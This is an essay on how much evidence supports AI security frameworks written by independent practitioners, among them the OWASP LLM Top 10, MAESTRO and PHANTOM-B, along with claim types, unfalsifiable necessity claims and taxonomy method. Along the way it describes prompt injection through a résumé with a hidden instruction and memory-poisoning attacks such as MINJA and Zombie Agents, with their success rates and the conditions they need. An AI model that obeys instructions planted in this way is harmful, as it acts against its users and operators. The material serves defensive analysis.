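# Rigour and Evidence in AI Security Frameworks Written by Independent Practitioners

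## What practitioner frameworks for AI security are and where they come from

AI security is the practice of protecting AI systems from people who would tamper with or misuse them. Much of it starts with a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and how. A bank planning to give a chatbot access to customer accounts might note that a customer could get the chatbot to reveal someone else's balance, and then decide what to do about it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026), a recap of a conference talk by the security consultant Adam Shostack, reduces threat modeling to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job.

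Most teams start from an existing framework when they ask what can go wrong with a system. In AI security, these frameworks often come from independent practitioners, people who build, attack or defend systems for a living and publish ideas without a commission from a university, government laboratory or standards body. A practitioner framework is a threat list, taxonomy, attack chain, scoring scheme or threat-finding method written from working experience and published before systematic testing. Until someone tests it, most of its content is conjecture, meaning claims that come with reasons but nobody has yet checked against observations that could refute them.

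### Five forms

A threat list names the dangers its authors think matter most, usually in order. The best-known AI example is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation that relies heavily on volunteers. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The list's first entry is prompt injection, which is input that makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not intend. In one scenario from a draft by OWASP (2023), a job applicant hides an instruction in a résumé, and the model that summarises applications recommends the applicant regardless of the rest of the résumé.

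A taxonomy sorts threats into categories, so that two people who see the same attack can classify it the same way. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) divides attacks into 19 objectives (what the attacker wants), 40 techniques (how the attacker gets it) and 112 subtechniques. For example, direct prompt injection is a technique under the objective of hijacking a system's goal. Cisco is a large vendor, not an independent practitioner, but a taxonomy has the same form whoever uses it. A taxonomy that aims for full coverage needs a category for every threat, so it is more ambitious than a top-ten list, which deliberately leaves some out.

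An attack chain lists the steps of an attack in order. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) describes one against an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, often with access to other software. The attacker breaks into the infrastructure on which the agent runs, uses that access to plant bad data in the agent's data store, and so corrupts the underlying model at its next update. The chain fails if any step fails, so someone who doubts it can test each step separately.

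A scoring scheme gives each threat a number or grade. OWASP (2023) pointed newsletter readers to Microsoft's Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems, one of several documents connected with bug bounties, the payments companies make to outsiders who report flaws. Many practitioners use a simpler scheme and multiply a guess at likelihood by a guess at impact. A threat rated 4 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 out of 5 for impact scores 20 out of 25.

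Threat-finding methods supply questions and leave the user to find the answers. The classic one is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. The letters stand for:

- Spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- Tampering with data or code
- Repudiation, or denying an action when no record can prove it
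- Information disclosure
- Denial of service, or making a system unavailable
- Elevation of privilege, or gaining rights one should not have

To use STRIDE, an analyst takes a diagram of a system and asks how each of the six types of threat could occur in each part. STRIDE predates language models, and researchers have since run experiments on it. Shostack's PHANTOM-B, described below, is an attempt at the same kind of method for AI.

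Most real frameworks mix these forms. In an invented case, which we'll call the example framework, a consultant publishes twelve threats to AI agents with long-term memory, meaning agents that keep notes from one session to the next. The consultant groups the threats into four categories, scores each by multiplying likelihood by impact, and recommends one control, a filter on what may be written to memory. This document combines a threat list, a taxonomy and a scoring scheme with a claim about a defence. Each part can be right or wrong independently of the others, so the twelve threats could all be real even if the filter is useless or the scores are meaningless.

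### How the OWASP list began

In the spring of 2023 Steve Wilson, chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security, started reading about the security of large language models (LLMs). In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his later book, he recalls finding a fairly large literature on AI security in general but very little organised research on LLMs. He collected the papers and blog posts he could find and had ChatGPT summarise them. He then gave ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's existing top ten for web applications and asked it to draft a similar list for LLMs. Without mentioning that the draft was mostly machine-generated, he sent it to Jeff Williams, a colleague at Contrast Security and a founder of OWASP, who had written the original web list.

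In The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, recorded a couple of weeks after the project opened, Wilson says he did a lot of research and wrote the list "just for fun". He says he felt rather embarrassed about sending it to Williams, who replied that it was better than the usual first attempt at a top ten and that he should submit it as an OWASP project. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means* reports that Wilson worked alone on version 0.1 over a single weekend.

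ChatGPT's part in the draft matters less than it may seem. The draft condensed other people's papers and blog posts, and its entries would have been conjecture even if Wilson had written every word himself. It matters more that Wilson wanted Williams to judge whether the list looked novel and worth pursuing. An experienced reader can do that without checking whether any entry is true.

OWASP's board approved the project. In its 23 May announcement, OWASP (2023) explained that the project was needed because coders and security researchers had plenty of scattered writing on LLM threats but no single vetted resource. Wilson told Security Boulevard (*OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, 2023) that he had expected 10 or 15 people to be interested. By then, 260 had joined and were working to an eight-week timetable.

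The draft changed quickly under review. With version 0.5, dated 1 July, OWASP (2023) reported that the group had kept half of the original "straw man" entries and replaced the rest. The sources were still thin in places. Of the nine references under prompt injection in that version, three are research papers, one is OpenAI documentation and five are posts on blogs or personal sites. For the release candidate, OWASP (2023) had a team of at least 12 experts examine each entry.

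OWASP (2023) published version 1.0, the first full edition of the list, on 1 August 2023. It credits an international team of nearly 500 experts, of whom just over 125 contributed actively. By OWASP's account, the team brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 possible threats, cut them to ten through several rounds of voting, and put the entries out for public review. The final list began with prompt injection and ended with model theft, and included poisoned training data, excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) and overreliance on model output.

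Those hundreds of people supplied judgement. OWASP's account of the process includes no count of how often each kind of attack occurred. The order of the entries, well before OWASP's 2026 ranking method, was also based on judgement. John Sotiropoulos, a core contributor, told Infosecurity Magazine that prompt injection came first because developers face it regardless of the model, while insecure plugins ranked lower because they matter only to people who use plugins. His argument about exposure is sensible, but it involves no measurement of harm.

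The origin of a list becomes less clear as the list becomes established. By March 2025 the project had grown into a wider programme on generative AI, and OWASP (2025) promoted it to flagship status, which it gives to projects it considers mature, active and strategic. A few months later, *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025), a paper from an industry group, described the LLM Top 10 as a distillation of thousands of vulnerability reports. That description may fit some later work at OWASP, but it does not match OWASP's own account of the first edition, and a reader who saw only the later description would wrongly believe that the 2023 list was based on such data.

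### MAESTRO and PHANTOM-B

The OWASP list grew out of one person's draft, and newer frameworks often start the same way. Ken Huang, who runs a consultancy and co-chairs working groups at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO on the Alliance's blog on 6 February 2025. The name stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Huang divides an agent system into seven layers:

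1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks (the toolkits developers use to build agents)
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and one another

Each layer in MAESTRO has its own threat list, and the top layer's list has thirteen entries, including impersonated agents and manipulated pricing. The user works through six steps: break the system into the layers, look for threats within each layer, look for threats that cross between layers, rate likelihood and impact, plan defences, then put them in place and keep monitoring. MAESTRO therefore combines a threat list, a taxonomy, a scoring scheme and a threat-finding method, and includes an attack chain as an illustration.

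Huang supports MAESTRO by arguing that six older methods, including STRIDE, don't deal adequately with an agent's unpredictable decisions, poisoned training data or collusion between agents. The rest of his support consists of hypothetical examples, such as an attacker who floods an agent with requests until it stops working. He reports no attack that he ran, no count of incidents and no trial showing that teams find more threats with MAESTRO than without it. His argument about the older methods is also weaker than it looks, because an analyst using STRIDE could well consider poisoned data under tampering, even though no category names it. Only a trial with real analysts would show whether they do. Other practitioners had practical worries, and in *Decoding Mastro*, Tarandach, Coles and Romeo discussed whether developers would find MAESTRO too complex.

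*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) is much smaller, with eight threats whose initials spell the name: prompt injection, hallucination (output at odds with facts or common sense), anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person with intentions), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering, and biases. The team asks how each threat could arise at each language model in a system diagram. Shostack leaves out threats that concern only the people who train models, and he also leaves out defences. He wants teams to treat the eight as "prompts, rather than categories", so a team that cannot decide which letter a threat belongs to has not misused the method. He does not claim that PHANTOM-B is a taxonomy, so testing it as one would not test his claims.

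PHANTOM-B came out of client work, where Shostack kept seeing that catalogues of AI threats took a long time to teach and led engineers back to things STRIDE already covered. He built it first on his own projects and then with cloud companies and banks, and held back earlier versions that he thought were not good enough. *Why PHANTOM-B?* goes further and describes it as "developed and validated" with such clients and usable on any LLM deployment in under an hour. The white paper doesn't report how many teams tried it, what they found, or what they compared it with. It has a table rating seven tools for effort and detail, but the ratings are Shostack's own, and most of MAESTRO's row reads "not evaluated". The one study he cites, on how few documents an attacker needs to poison a model, is evidence about one of the eight threats, but not about whether the eight prompts help anybody find threats.

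Shostack thanks Loren Kohnfelder, one of STRIDE's two originators, as a reviewer, and ChatGPT for the acrostic. He advises people who are undecided to try the method. That is reasonable for a free tool that fits on a wallet card, although a team that tries it alone will learn only whether it was quick and pleasant to use, not what it missed.

### Why the frameworks come before the research

The plainest reason is speed. Wilson told The Application Security Podcast in 2023 that companies were rushing language-model features to market with no foundational knowledge of how to do it safely, and that a project aiming to publish a year later would end up covering an entirely different field. A careful experiment takes months and needs a stable subject. In February 2026, Leath and Huang still complained in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that AI agents were running in production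 while threat models for them were not yet in use. Chang and colleagues likewise report that only 29 percent of companies in Cisco's own research called themselves fully equipped against AI threats, though the figure deserves some caution because Cisco sells the equipment.

Records of real incidents could substitute for experiments if there were enough of them, but companies have little to gain from publishing how their chatbots leaked data, and many such cases never reach anyone compiling a list. AI companies were not open about flaws either. Infosecurity Magazine noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already drawn extensive criticism for saying too little about vulnerabilities, and Wilson guessed that OpenAI had settled for "security by obscurity" for the time being. Someone drafting a threat list that spring could draw on demonstrations and blog posts but had no way to calculate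 how common each kind of attack was.

Defenders also needed a shared vocabulary. Wilson's expert group argued over what counts as a vulnerability in a language model and what to call prompt injection. Wilson said toolmakers were stuck too, because it is hard to automate a check for an undefined flaw. A shared name lets a tester report a problem and a developer look it up, long before anyone knows how common the problem is. Shared names also give a draft authority early. In July 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services cited version 0.5 of the OWASP list in an advisory on AI and health-sector cybersecurity, while OWASP was still calling that version a preview.

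### Peer review and grey literature

In peer review, independent specialists assess a work before a journal, conference or institution accepts it. OWASP's voting and public comment resemble this process, as does the feedback Shostack collected, some of it from anonymous reviewers. These checks may have caught as many mistakes as a journal's would, but the people who wanted to publish the document also decided whether to publish it. The OWASP list, MAESTRO and PHANTOM-B are all grey literature, which consists of white papers, blog posts, slide decks and project pages that people and organisations issue themselves, outside journals and academic presses. Commercial interests are common in grey literature. Wilson's employer sells application-security tools, and Shostack's launch post advertises his training courses. These interests don't make a framework wrong, but they are a reason to ask for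 the data behind a word like "validated".

Who wrote a document and where it was published don't determine how much evidence it contains. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that language models consistently invent web addresses for real brands. The team then monitored which of these addresses attackers registered, and reports predicting their use 18 to 51 days ahead. This is empirical work by practitioners, published in a company report, and the prediction could have failed. By contrast, a set of attack categories that a professor derives by reasoning alone is still a conjecture after a journal publishes it.

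## Separating conjecture from finding, claim by claim

Since the parts of a framework can be right or wrong separately, each of its claims needs its own evidence. Software assurance, the work of giving people grounds for trusting a program, handles this by splitting claims up. In *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, a claim is a statement that someone can check for truth, a large claim breaks down into smaller ones, and an argument explains why each piece of evidence supports its claim. The same treatment works for a threat list. Practitioner frameworks make seven kinds of claim:

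| Kind of claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: what a term means | People can use it to sort real cases | A case that clearly belongs but falls outside, or the reverse |
| Existence: this attack is possible | One success under stated conditions | Nothing conclusive, though repeated failure under those conditions counts against it |
| Frequency: how often it happens | Incident counts for a known number of systems over a known period | A count well outside the stated range |
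| Coverage: the list is complete | Independent searches that turn up nothing new | One valid threat missing from the list |
| Efficacy: this control helps | Fewer successful attacks with the control than without it | No difference in a test large enough to show one |
| Necessity: without this control you are insecure | Breaches of systems that lack the control, which fall far short of proof | No possible observation |
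| Usefulness: people find more threats with this method | A trial in which teams using it find more valid threats | No difference in a trial large enough to show one |

One success proves that an attack is possible, but a hundred failures don't prove it impossible, since the next attempt may work. One missing threat refutes a claim of complete coverage, but no search can prove such a claim. Evidence can neither prove nor refute a claim of necessity.

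### Six sentences from the example framework

The consultant's example framework could contain these six sentences:

- "Memory poisoning means getting an agent to store content that makes it act against its user's interests in a later session." (definition)
- "An attacker who can only chat with the agent can poison its memory." (existence)
- "Likelihood of memory poisoning: 4 out of 5." (frequency)
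- "The twelve threats cover every way of attacking an agent's memory." (coverage)
- "A filter on memory writes prevents poisoning, and no agent is secure without one." (efficacy, then necessity)
- "Teams that use this list find threats they would otherwise miss." (usefulness)

*Defining Information Security* holds that a good definition of security has no counterexamples, actual or possible. The consultant's definition of memory poisoning fails this test. Suppose a patient misremembers a dose and asks a health agent to note it down, and the agent later gives bad advice. This case fits the definition even though nobody attacked the agent. The consultant can fix the definition without an experiment by requiring that an attacker be involved.

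The claim that an attacker can poison memory just by chatting has good support. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MINJA, an attack that plants lasting malicious records through queries alone. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that, under idealised conditions, MINJA had success rates of over 95 percent for planting a record and 70 percent for the attack itself. The same paper tested such attacks on agents that work with health records, and found them far less effective when the agents' memories already held legitimate entries. The consultant's claim still holds, because the consultant wrote only that an attacker "can" do this, but the result weakens the stronger claim that such attacks usually work.

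A claim that an attack is possible should also state the conditions the attack needs. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises Zombie Agents, an earlier demonstration in which malicious web pages plant instructions in an agent's memory, because the attack needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would stop it. The survey cautions that the rate at which stored records take effect is not the success rate of the whole attack. If an attacker plants a record in half of all attempts, and 60 percent of planted records later take effect, the attack works 30 percent of the time.

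None of these percentages is relevant to the likelihood score. Researchers decide how often to attack their own test agents, so a laboratory success rate doesn't measure how often criminals try. The score also isn't tied to a time period or population, so no incident count could contradict it. Incident counts could contradict a more specific claim, such as "At least 1 in 20 deployed agents with long-term memory will suffer a poisoning attack this year."

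The coverage claim is easier to attack. The survey reports that MPBench, a set of tests for memory poisoning, examines four routes into memory. In one, an attacker plants a malicious procedure, which the agent saves as a skill and reuses. If the consultant's twelve threats all concern false facts, this one case refutes the claim that the list is complete. Often nobody knows that a threat is missing until someone exploits it. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of an image-cropping tool that Google introduced in 2018. Five years later, security researchers found that the tool only marked part of the picture as cropped and left the data in the file. The requirement that cropping delete the removed data is obvious in hindsight, but nobody had listed it before the flaw was found.

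The sentence about the filter makes two claims. The first, that a filter prevents poisoning, is about efficacy and is too vague to test as written. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes three kinds of defence that act when an agent writes to memory: scanning the content, recording where each entry came from and admitting only verified ones, and scoring entries for how unusual they look. These could perform very differently. A filter's strictness also matters. In the health-record experiments, a filter with a badly chosen threshold either blocked every entry or missed subtle attacks. Because a filter that blocks every entry prevents poisoning but also stops the agent from storing new memories, the consultant has to state how many honest entries the filter may reject.

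The second half, that no agent is secure without a filter, is a necessity claim, and researchers make such claims too. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that protecting an agent from memory poisoning "requires" controls on what the agent writes to memory, rather than checks on incoming text. The reasoning is sensible, because poisoned entries can look like ordinary facts or policies, and a filter that searches incoming text for suspicious commands will miss them. But the experiments used a single model, and testing more models would show only that input filters fail or that write controls help, not that write controls are necessary. *The Price of Safety* lists defences that act later, by weighing memories according to trust when the agent retrieves them or checking a memory just before it affects a decision. Whether these would work as well is an open question, so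 "requires" is stronger than the evidence supports.

As for the claim that teams find more threats with the list, a competent team might have found all twelve unaided.

### Why no observation can remove a control

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explains what is wrong with necessity claims. His argument starts from the fact that people can see a system is insecure when it fails, but no observation shows that a system is secure. This argument applies to the memory filter.

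1. Let S be the set of agents that will never suffer a harmful memory attack, and let F be the set of agents that have the filter.
2. "The filter is sufficient" means that every agent in F is also in S, or F ⊆ S. One successful attack on an agent with the filter refutes this.
3. "The filter is necessary" means that every agent in S is also in F, or S ⊆ F. To refute this, someone must produce an agent that has no filter and will never suffer a harmful attack.
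4. Nobody can produce such an agent, because "never" includes the future. Ten quiet years are compatible with a disaster in the eleventh.
5. So no possible observation refutes the claim that the filter is necessary.

Herley mentions that he used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Someone who claims such passwords are insecure can always reply that his luck hasn't run out yet, so his experience can't disprove the claim, however long it continues.

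Herley argues that a formal proof can't show a control is necessary without a premise that already contains the conclusion, such as an assumption that attackers can and will do a certain thing. Weakening the claim from "will be attacked" to "can be attacked" doesn't make it testable, because nobody can observe that an attack is impossible. Calling the advice a "best practice", as he notes OWASP did with its password guidance, avoids the problem by making no claim.

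A more promising way around this problem is to define security as meeting a list of goals, perhaps drawn from a threat model. If the goal is to resist 500 specified poisoning attempts, an agent that resists all 500 without a filter shows that the filter isn't necessary for that goal. But we still can't show that a goal is unnecessary for preventing real harm. A successful attack on a system that meets every goal shows that the list was too short, but no event shows that it was too long.

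This produces what Herley calls a ratchet, in which each new attack is a reason to add a control but no observation is ever a reason to remove one. Authors also slip easily from "sufficient" to "necessary", because the same evidence seems to support both and nothing can refute the claim that a control is necessary. The consultant makes this slip within a single sentence, and any real success the filter has in tests will make the untestable claim that it is necessary sound better founded.

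The effort of following security rules adds up. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a breach at one site from spreading to others. Someone who treats this as necessary for 100 accounts, with random passwords of 40 bits each, must memorise 4,525 random bits, which Herley equates to the first 1,362 places of pi. People can't follow every rule, so they have to choose, but they can't use untestable claims to rank the rules. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed greatly over which pieces of advice mattered most.

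The history of password rules shows how long such advice can last. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, trace the rule requiring digits and special characters to the late 1970s, when two researchers expected it to push people towards random-looking passwords. The same researchers recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which was good advice but made it hard to see what people were choosing. A US government standard helped to spread the rule, and about three decades passed before studies of real passwords refuted the prediction about how people would behave. That prediction was the main reason for believing "You need special characters to be secure", but the claim itself is still impossible to refute.

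Herley (2016) went further in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a talk given that August, and blamed slow progress in security on this failure to correct mistakes. The password story doesn't establish this much bigger claim, because fast-changing technology and secrecy about breaches could also have slowed the field down.

### A weaker claim that measurement can reach

Under Herley's argument, the consultant can still recommend the filter on the more modest grounds that agents with it are less likely to suffer a harmful memory attack over a stated period than agents without it. Herley accepts claims of this form because a comparison that finds no difference would count against them. Testing them also produces an effect size, which lets a buyer compare the filter with other ways of spending the money.

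Defenders of the similar-sounding claim "the filter improves security" can explain away a null result. Herley gives three such explanations, each of which can be reasonable. A control may matter only when another defence fails, just as lifeboats make no difference to a voyage unless the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for the time being. Or the attack may be too rare for the comparison to have detected a difference. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a useful study would have to follow millions of users for several years.

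His remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which the control should make a visible difference. For the filter, the conditions might be that the agents read web pages written by strangers, attackers are actively planting false records, and no other defence checks what the agents retrieve. If all three hold and the two groups fare equally well, the consultant has to give up the claim. A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't work, because anyone can say after a null result that the attackers weren't motivated enough.

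Even the modest claim can require a large study to test in the field. Suppose that 1 in 200 agents without the filter suffers harm in a year and that the filter halves this rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs about 9,400 agents in each group for a full year. The groups also need to be alike, since companies that buy memory filters probably take more care in other ways. A laboratory test is much easier to run because the researchers launch the attacks themselves, but it measures how many attacks succeed, which is weak evidence of how much harm the filter prevents in practice. Herley and van Oorschot report that reliable measurements of outcomes are rare throughout security. They knew of no trial showing that people who follow the standard password rules, or heed certificate warnings, fare better than people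 who don't.

Herley's argument also has less force against a necessity claim with a deadline, because his proof concerns events with no time limit. An afternoon of testing could refute the claim that "without a filter, this agent will store a poisoned record within 100 MINJA queries." The broad version that frameworks tend to print remains untestable because it has no named attack and no deadline.

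### Whether security is a special case

Herley and Paul van Oorschot, a computer scientist at Carleton University, published their review in 2017, after about a decade of official efforts to create a "science of security". They found that people in the field regularly confuse deduction with induction. Deduction derives conclusions from assumptions, and those conclusions are certain if the assumptions hold. Induction generalises from observations and can always turn out wrong. Even the claim that a 128-bit key is more secure than a 64-bit key mixes the two. If "more secure" just means "longer", the claim is true by definition and gives no information about the world. If it means that fewer people will lose their data, its truth depends on whether attackers guess keys at all, because a longer key doesn't stop an attacker who steals it.

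A framework's author can make the same mistake without any mathematics. The claim "Poisoned records cannot harm the agent if the filter keeps them out" is true even of a filter that has never kept anything out. Whether a particular filter recognises poisoned records is an inductive question, so answering it requires testing.

The review also found no agreement on what "scientific" means in security. Dan Geer, a judge for a US National Security Agency prize in the field, wrote that the judges' views "vary rather a lot". Some cared most about purpose, some about reproducibility, and others hoped for a unifying theory or insisted on hypotheses and designed experiments. Herley and van Oorschot concluded that calls for "more science" achieve little unless they rule something out, because researchers can otherwise assume their current work already qualifies.

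Their own standard is close to that of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must risk refutation. They admit it leaves grey areas. Popper himself once wrote that Darwinism was not a testable theory, and later took it back. Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, object more broadly, arguing that common complaints about unscientific security research often rest on Logical Empiricism, a philosophical school whose views later scholars have largely revised or rejected. They want researchers to make structured observations, look for explanations that people can understand, and evaluate those explanations in many ways. On the blog Bentham's Gaze, Spring adds that security work already looks a lot like other sciences.

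For someone judging a framework, this dispute matters less than it might seem. An investigator's explanation of how one attacker poisoned one agent is knowledge even if it predicts nothing, and Popper's test undervalues it. Spring and colleagues give reasons to value more kinds of evidence, but the claim that "no agent is secure without a filter" has no evidence of any kind that could settle it.

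Many practitioners would say that this asks too much of security because an adaptive attacker, unlike a storm, learns how a defence works and changes the attack to suit it. Herley and van Oorschot reply that standards of evidence have never depended on how easy a subject is to study, and that researchers have made progress on pathogens, which evolve, and planets, which can't be rearranged. They add that unscientific fields often claim to be unique, and that security would resemble them if it did the same.

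They are right that adversaries don't excuse anyone from providing evidence, but the comparison with pathogens is limited because a pathogen can't study a defence and plan around it. Roque (2017), in *Validating Computer Security Methods*, accepts their warning against excuses but still treats the adversary as a real difficulty, because an opponent can set out to make a method stop working. He quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's remark that the physicist "need not fear that nature will in time discover his tricks". Evidence for a control therefore goes out of date in a way that evidence about falling bodies doesn't. Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, make the general point that all security claims have a lifetime. The record of any test of the memory filter should therefore include its date and whether the attackers knew about the filter.

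### Growth through counterexamples

Böhme takes the view that if every claim about security eventually fails, the field could learn through those failures. He builds on the work of Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who argued that even mathematical theorems develop through counterexamples. Lakatos's best-known case is the rule that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. The rule holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6 = 2), but a solid shaped like a square picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians kept the rule, worked out which solids it applied to, and understood it better afterwards.

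Böhme proposes the same treatment for security. Researchers look for evidence that a system is insecure despite its protection, fix both the system and the method that was supposed to protect it, and repeat the search. His main example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, with 8,700 lines of code and about 200,000 lines of mathematical proof. The proof covered confidentiality. Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to do things, appeared four years later. The proof was correct, but its model of the system left out timing. Since then, people have known that seL4 must also keep its timing independent of its secrets.

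Herley and van Oorschot insist that no proof can guarantee the security of a real system. Böhme, writing partly in reply, agrees but thinks each counterexample can bring the proof and the system closer together. The same approach suits a threat list. When someone finds a poisoning attack that fits none of the consultant's four categories, the consultant can add a threat, redraw a category or narrow the claim of coverage, and should say publicly which change was made. A framework that has survived several such corrections deserves more trust than one that has never been corrected, if people were really trying to break it.

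Böhme's method doesn't stop Herley's ratchet. A counterexample in mathematics can show that a condition was unnecessary, but a new attack on a computer system shows only that something was missing. Timing was added to the list of things seL4 has to get right, and nothing was removed. Finding out that a control is a waste of effort requires a different kind of counterexample. For instance, researchers could remove the filter from half of a group of test agents and check whether attackers do any better. Security researchers probably get much less credit for showing that a defence is unnecessary than for breaking one.

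Practitioners can at least make such tests possible by writing down what would change their minds. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley recommends this to managers who want to know whether a policy is on the wrong track. People agree with this advice more readily than they follow it. Herley and van Oorschot describe a workshop whose organisers spent three years asking authors to state their hypotheses, and found that enforcing the rule would have left them without papers to discuss.

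Independent authors can do better without an institution's permission. *Measuring a scaffold from inside*, an article by the operator of an AI platform, presents eight predictions about the platform. Each comes with the evidence so far, a record that lets a reviewer check it, and the result that would count against it. The evidence is weak, as the operator acknowledges, because the operator wrote the tests and studied only one platform. In that format, the consultant's sentence about the filter might become: "In 1,000 MINJA attempts on an agent that already holds 500 legitimate memories, a filter that admits only entries from verified sources will at least halve the number of poisoned records stored and reject no more than 5 percent of legitimate entries." This is still a conjecture, but anyone with a test agent could now refute it if it is wrong.

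## Building threat categories that others can apply

A set of threat categories can't be false in the way the consultant's claim about the filter can, because sorting memory attacks by the attacker's goal is no more correct than sorting them by their route into memory. But an author who publishes categories also claims that other people can apply them. That claim can fail, because an incident may fit two categories or none, or two people may read the same report and put it in different categories.

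Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in computing and business. They judged that 24 had no real method beyond the researchers' sense of what seemed right. In their alternative, the taxonomy's author first identifies who will use it and why, then picks one overall characteristic that suits this purpose. The author drafts categories from cases or from theory and revises them until the taxonomy meets conditions fixed at the start.

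### From purpose to first draft

Nickerson and colleagues require every category to follow from an overall characteristic, which they call the meta-characteristic. In their example, computer buyers who want processing power need a taxonomy that divides computers by features such as memory and processor speed. Buyers who care more about how they will use the machine need one based on the user interface and how many applications can run at once.

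Suppose the consultant's first draft has the categories "web page attacks", "false facts", "data theft" and "hijacked skills". These mix a route, a type of content, a goal and a part of the agent. A web page that plants a false fact so that the agent later sends customer data to a stranger fits the first three. If the purpose is to help developers protect the agent's stored notes, the consultant could instead divide attacks by what the attacker does to those notes.

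Published work on prompt injection has the same problem on a larger scale. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compare 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, and report that these divide attacks along incompatible lines, such as route, impact or stage. Their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, classifies attacks only by how the attacker constructs the text to subvert the model. It has no class for memory poisoning, which they regard as a new channel for familiar kinds of text. That makes sense for someone generating test attacks, but would be of little use to the consultant's readers, who need to protect the channel.

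An author who has plenty of cases but little understanding of the subject should start from the cases and look for what they have in common, while one who understands the subject but has few cases should start from theory and then look for real examples. Nickerson and colleagues let authors switch between the two approaches in later rounds. Starting from theory, the consultant might reason that an attacker can plant, alter, read or remove a note, which gives four categories.

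Cases can then expose gaps in the theory. For example, an attacker might word a message so that the agent retrieves a genuine but outdated note and acts on it. The attacker hasn't added, changed, read or removed anything, so the attack fits none of the categories. We'll assume the consultant responds by limiting the taxonomy to attacks on the notes themselves.

The conditions for stopping should also be on paper before the sorting starts. Those that Nickerson and colleagues suggest include:

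- The author has examined every case, or a representative sample.
- Every category contains at least one case.
- The last round added, merged and split nothing.

The author also has to judge whether the taxonomy is concise, comprehensive and easy to extend, whether it separates cases that differ, and whether it helps to explain them. In security, a category may be empty only because nobody has tried that attack yet, so the rule against empty categories needs some care. An author who keeps such a category should mark it as anticipated.

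A final round of review that turns up no new threats is weak evidence that a list is complete if each round covers only a few incidents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested the effect of sample size using 3,211 records of failed runs, already sorted into a few broad categories and 26 specific labels. Random samples of 50 records contained every broad category but only 80.8 percent of the specific labels on average. Samples of 500 contained 95.4 percent, and even samples of 2,000 fell slightly short of the full set. A consultant who stopped after 50 incidents might therefore have the right categories but miss several individual threats. The test also cannot reveal failures that are absent from all 3,211 records.

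Researchers often leave these decisions out of their papers. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that people were applying the 2013 method inconsistently and without transparency. Just under half of the taxonomy-building papers it reviewed made clear when and why the researchers had stopped developing their taxonomy.

### Overlap and mixed levels

Nickerson and colleagues allow a taxonomy to have several dimensions, such as route and goal, but require each case to have exactly one value on each. Real attacks often combine methods, so some taxonomies relax this rule. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes threats along four dimensions, including the part of the system affected and the security property violated, and allows several labels on each. PIAtlas also lets one attack belong to several classes. When attacks can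 have several labels, label counts no longer add up to the number of attacks, and two people can partly agree about a case. Either rule can work if the author says which one applies.

Categories can also overlap because they differ in their level of detail. If the consultant lists "planting a false note" and "planting a false note through a shared calendar" as separate threats, every calendar attack fits both. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, has dealt with this problem for years in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of how attackers behave. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, place the catalogue at a middle level, between models such as STRIDE, which describe broad aims, and databases of individual software flaws and malicious programs. ATT&CK's entries are techniques, the actions by which attackers achieve a goal.

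When someone proposes a new technique, MITRE has to decide whether to add an entry or widen an existing one. Its staff ask what the action achieves, how attackers perform it, what they need for it, and who has used it. They also ask whether defenders would detect or block it differently from similar techniques. If an action isn't conceptually different in how attackers carry it out or how defenders respond, it probably belongs in an existing entry as a variation.

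One of Strom and colleagues' two examples is process injection, in which an attacker runs malicious code inside a legitimate program that is already running. Most ways of doing this follow the same sequence, and related methods leave different traces, such as a new file on disk. MITRE gave process injection its own entry and described the variations there.

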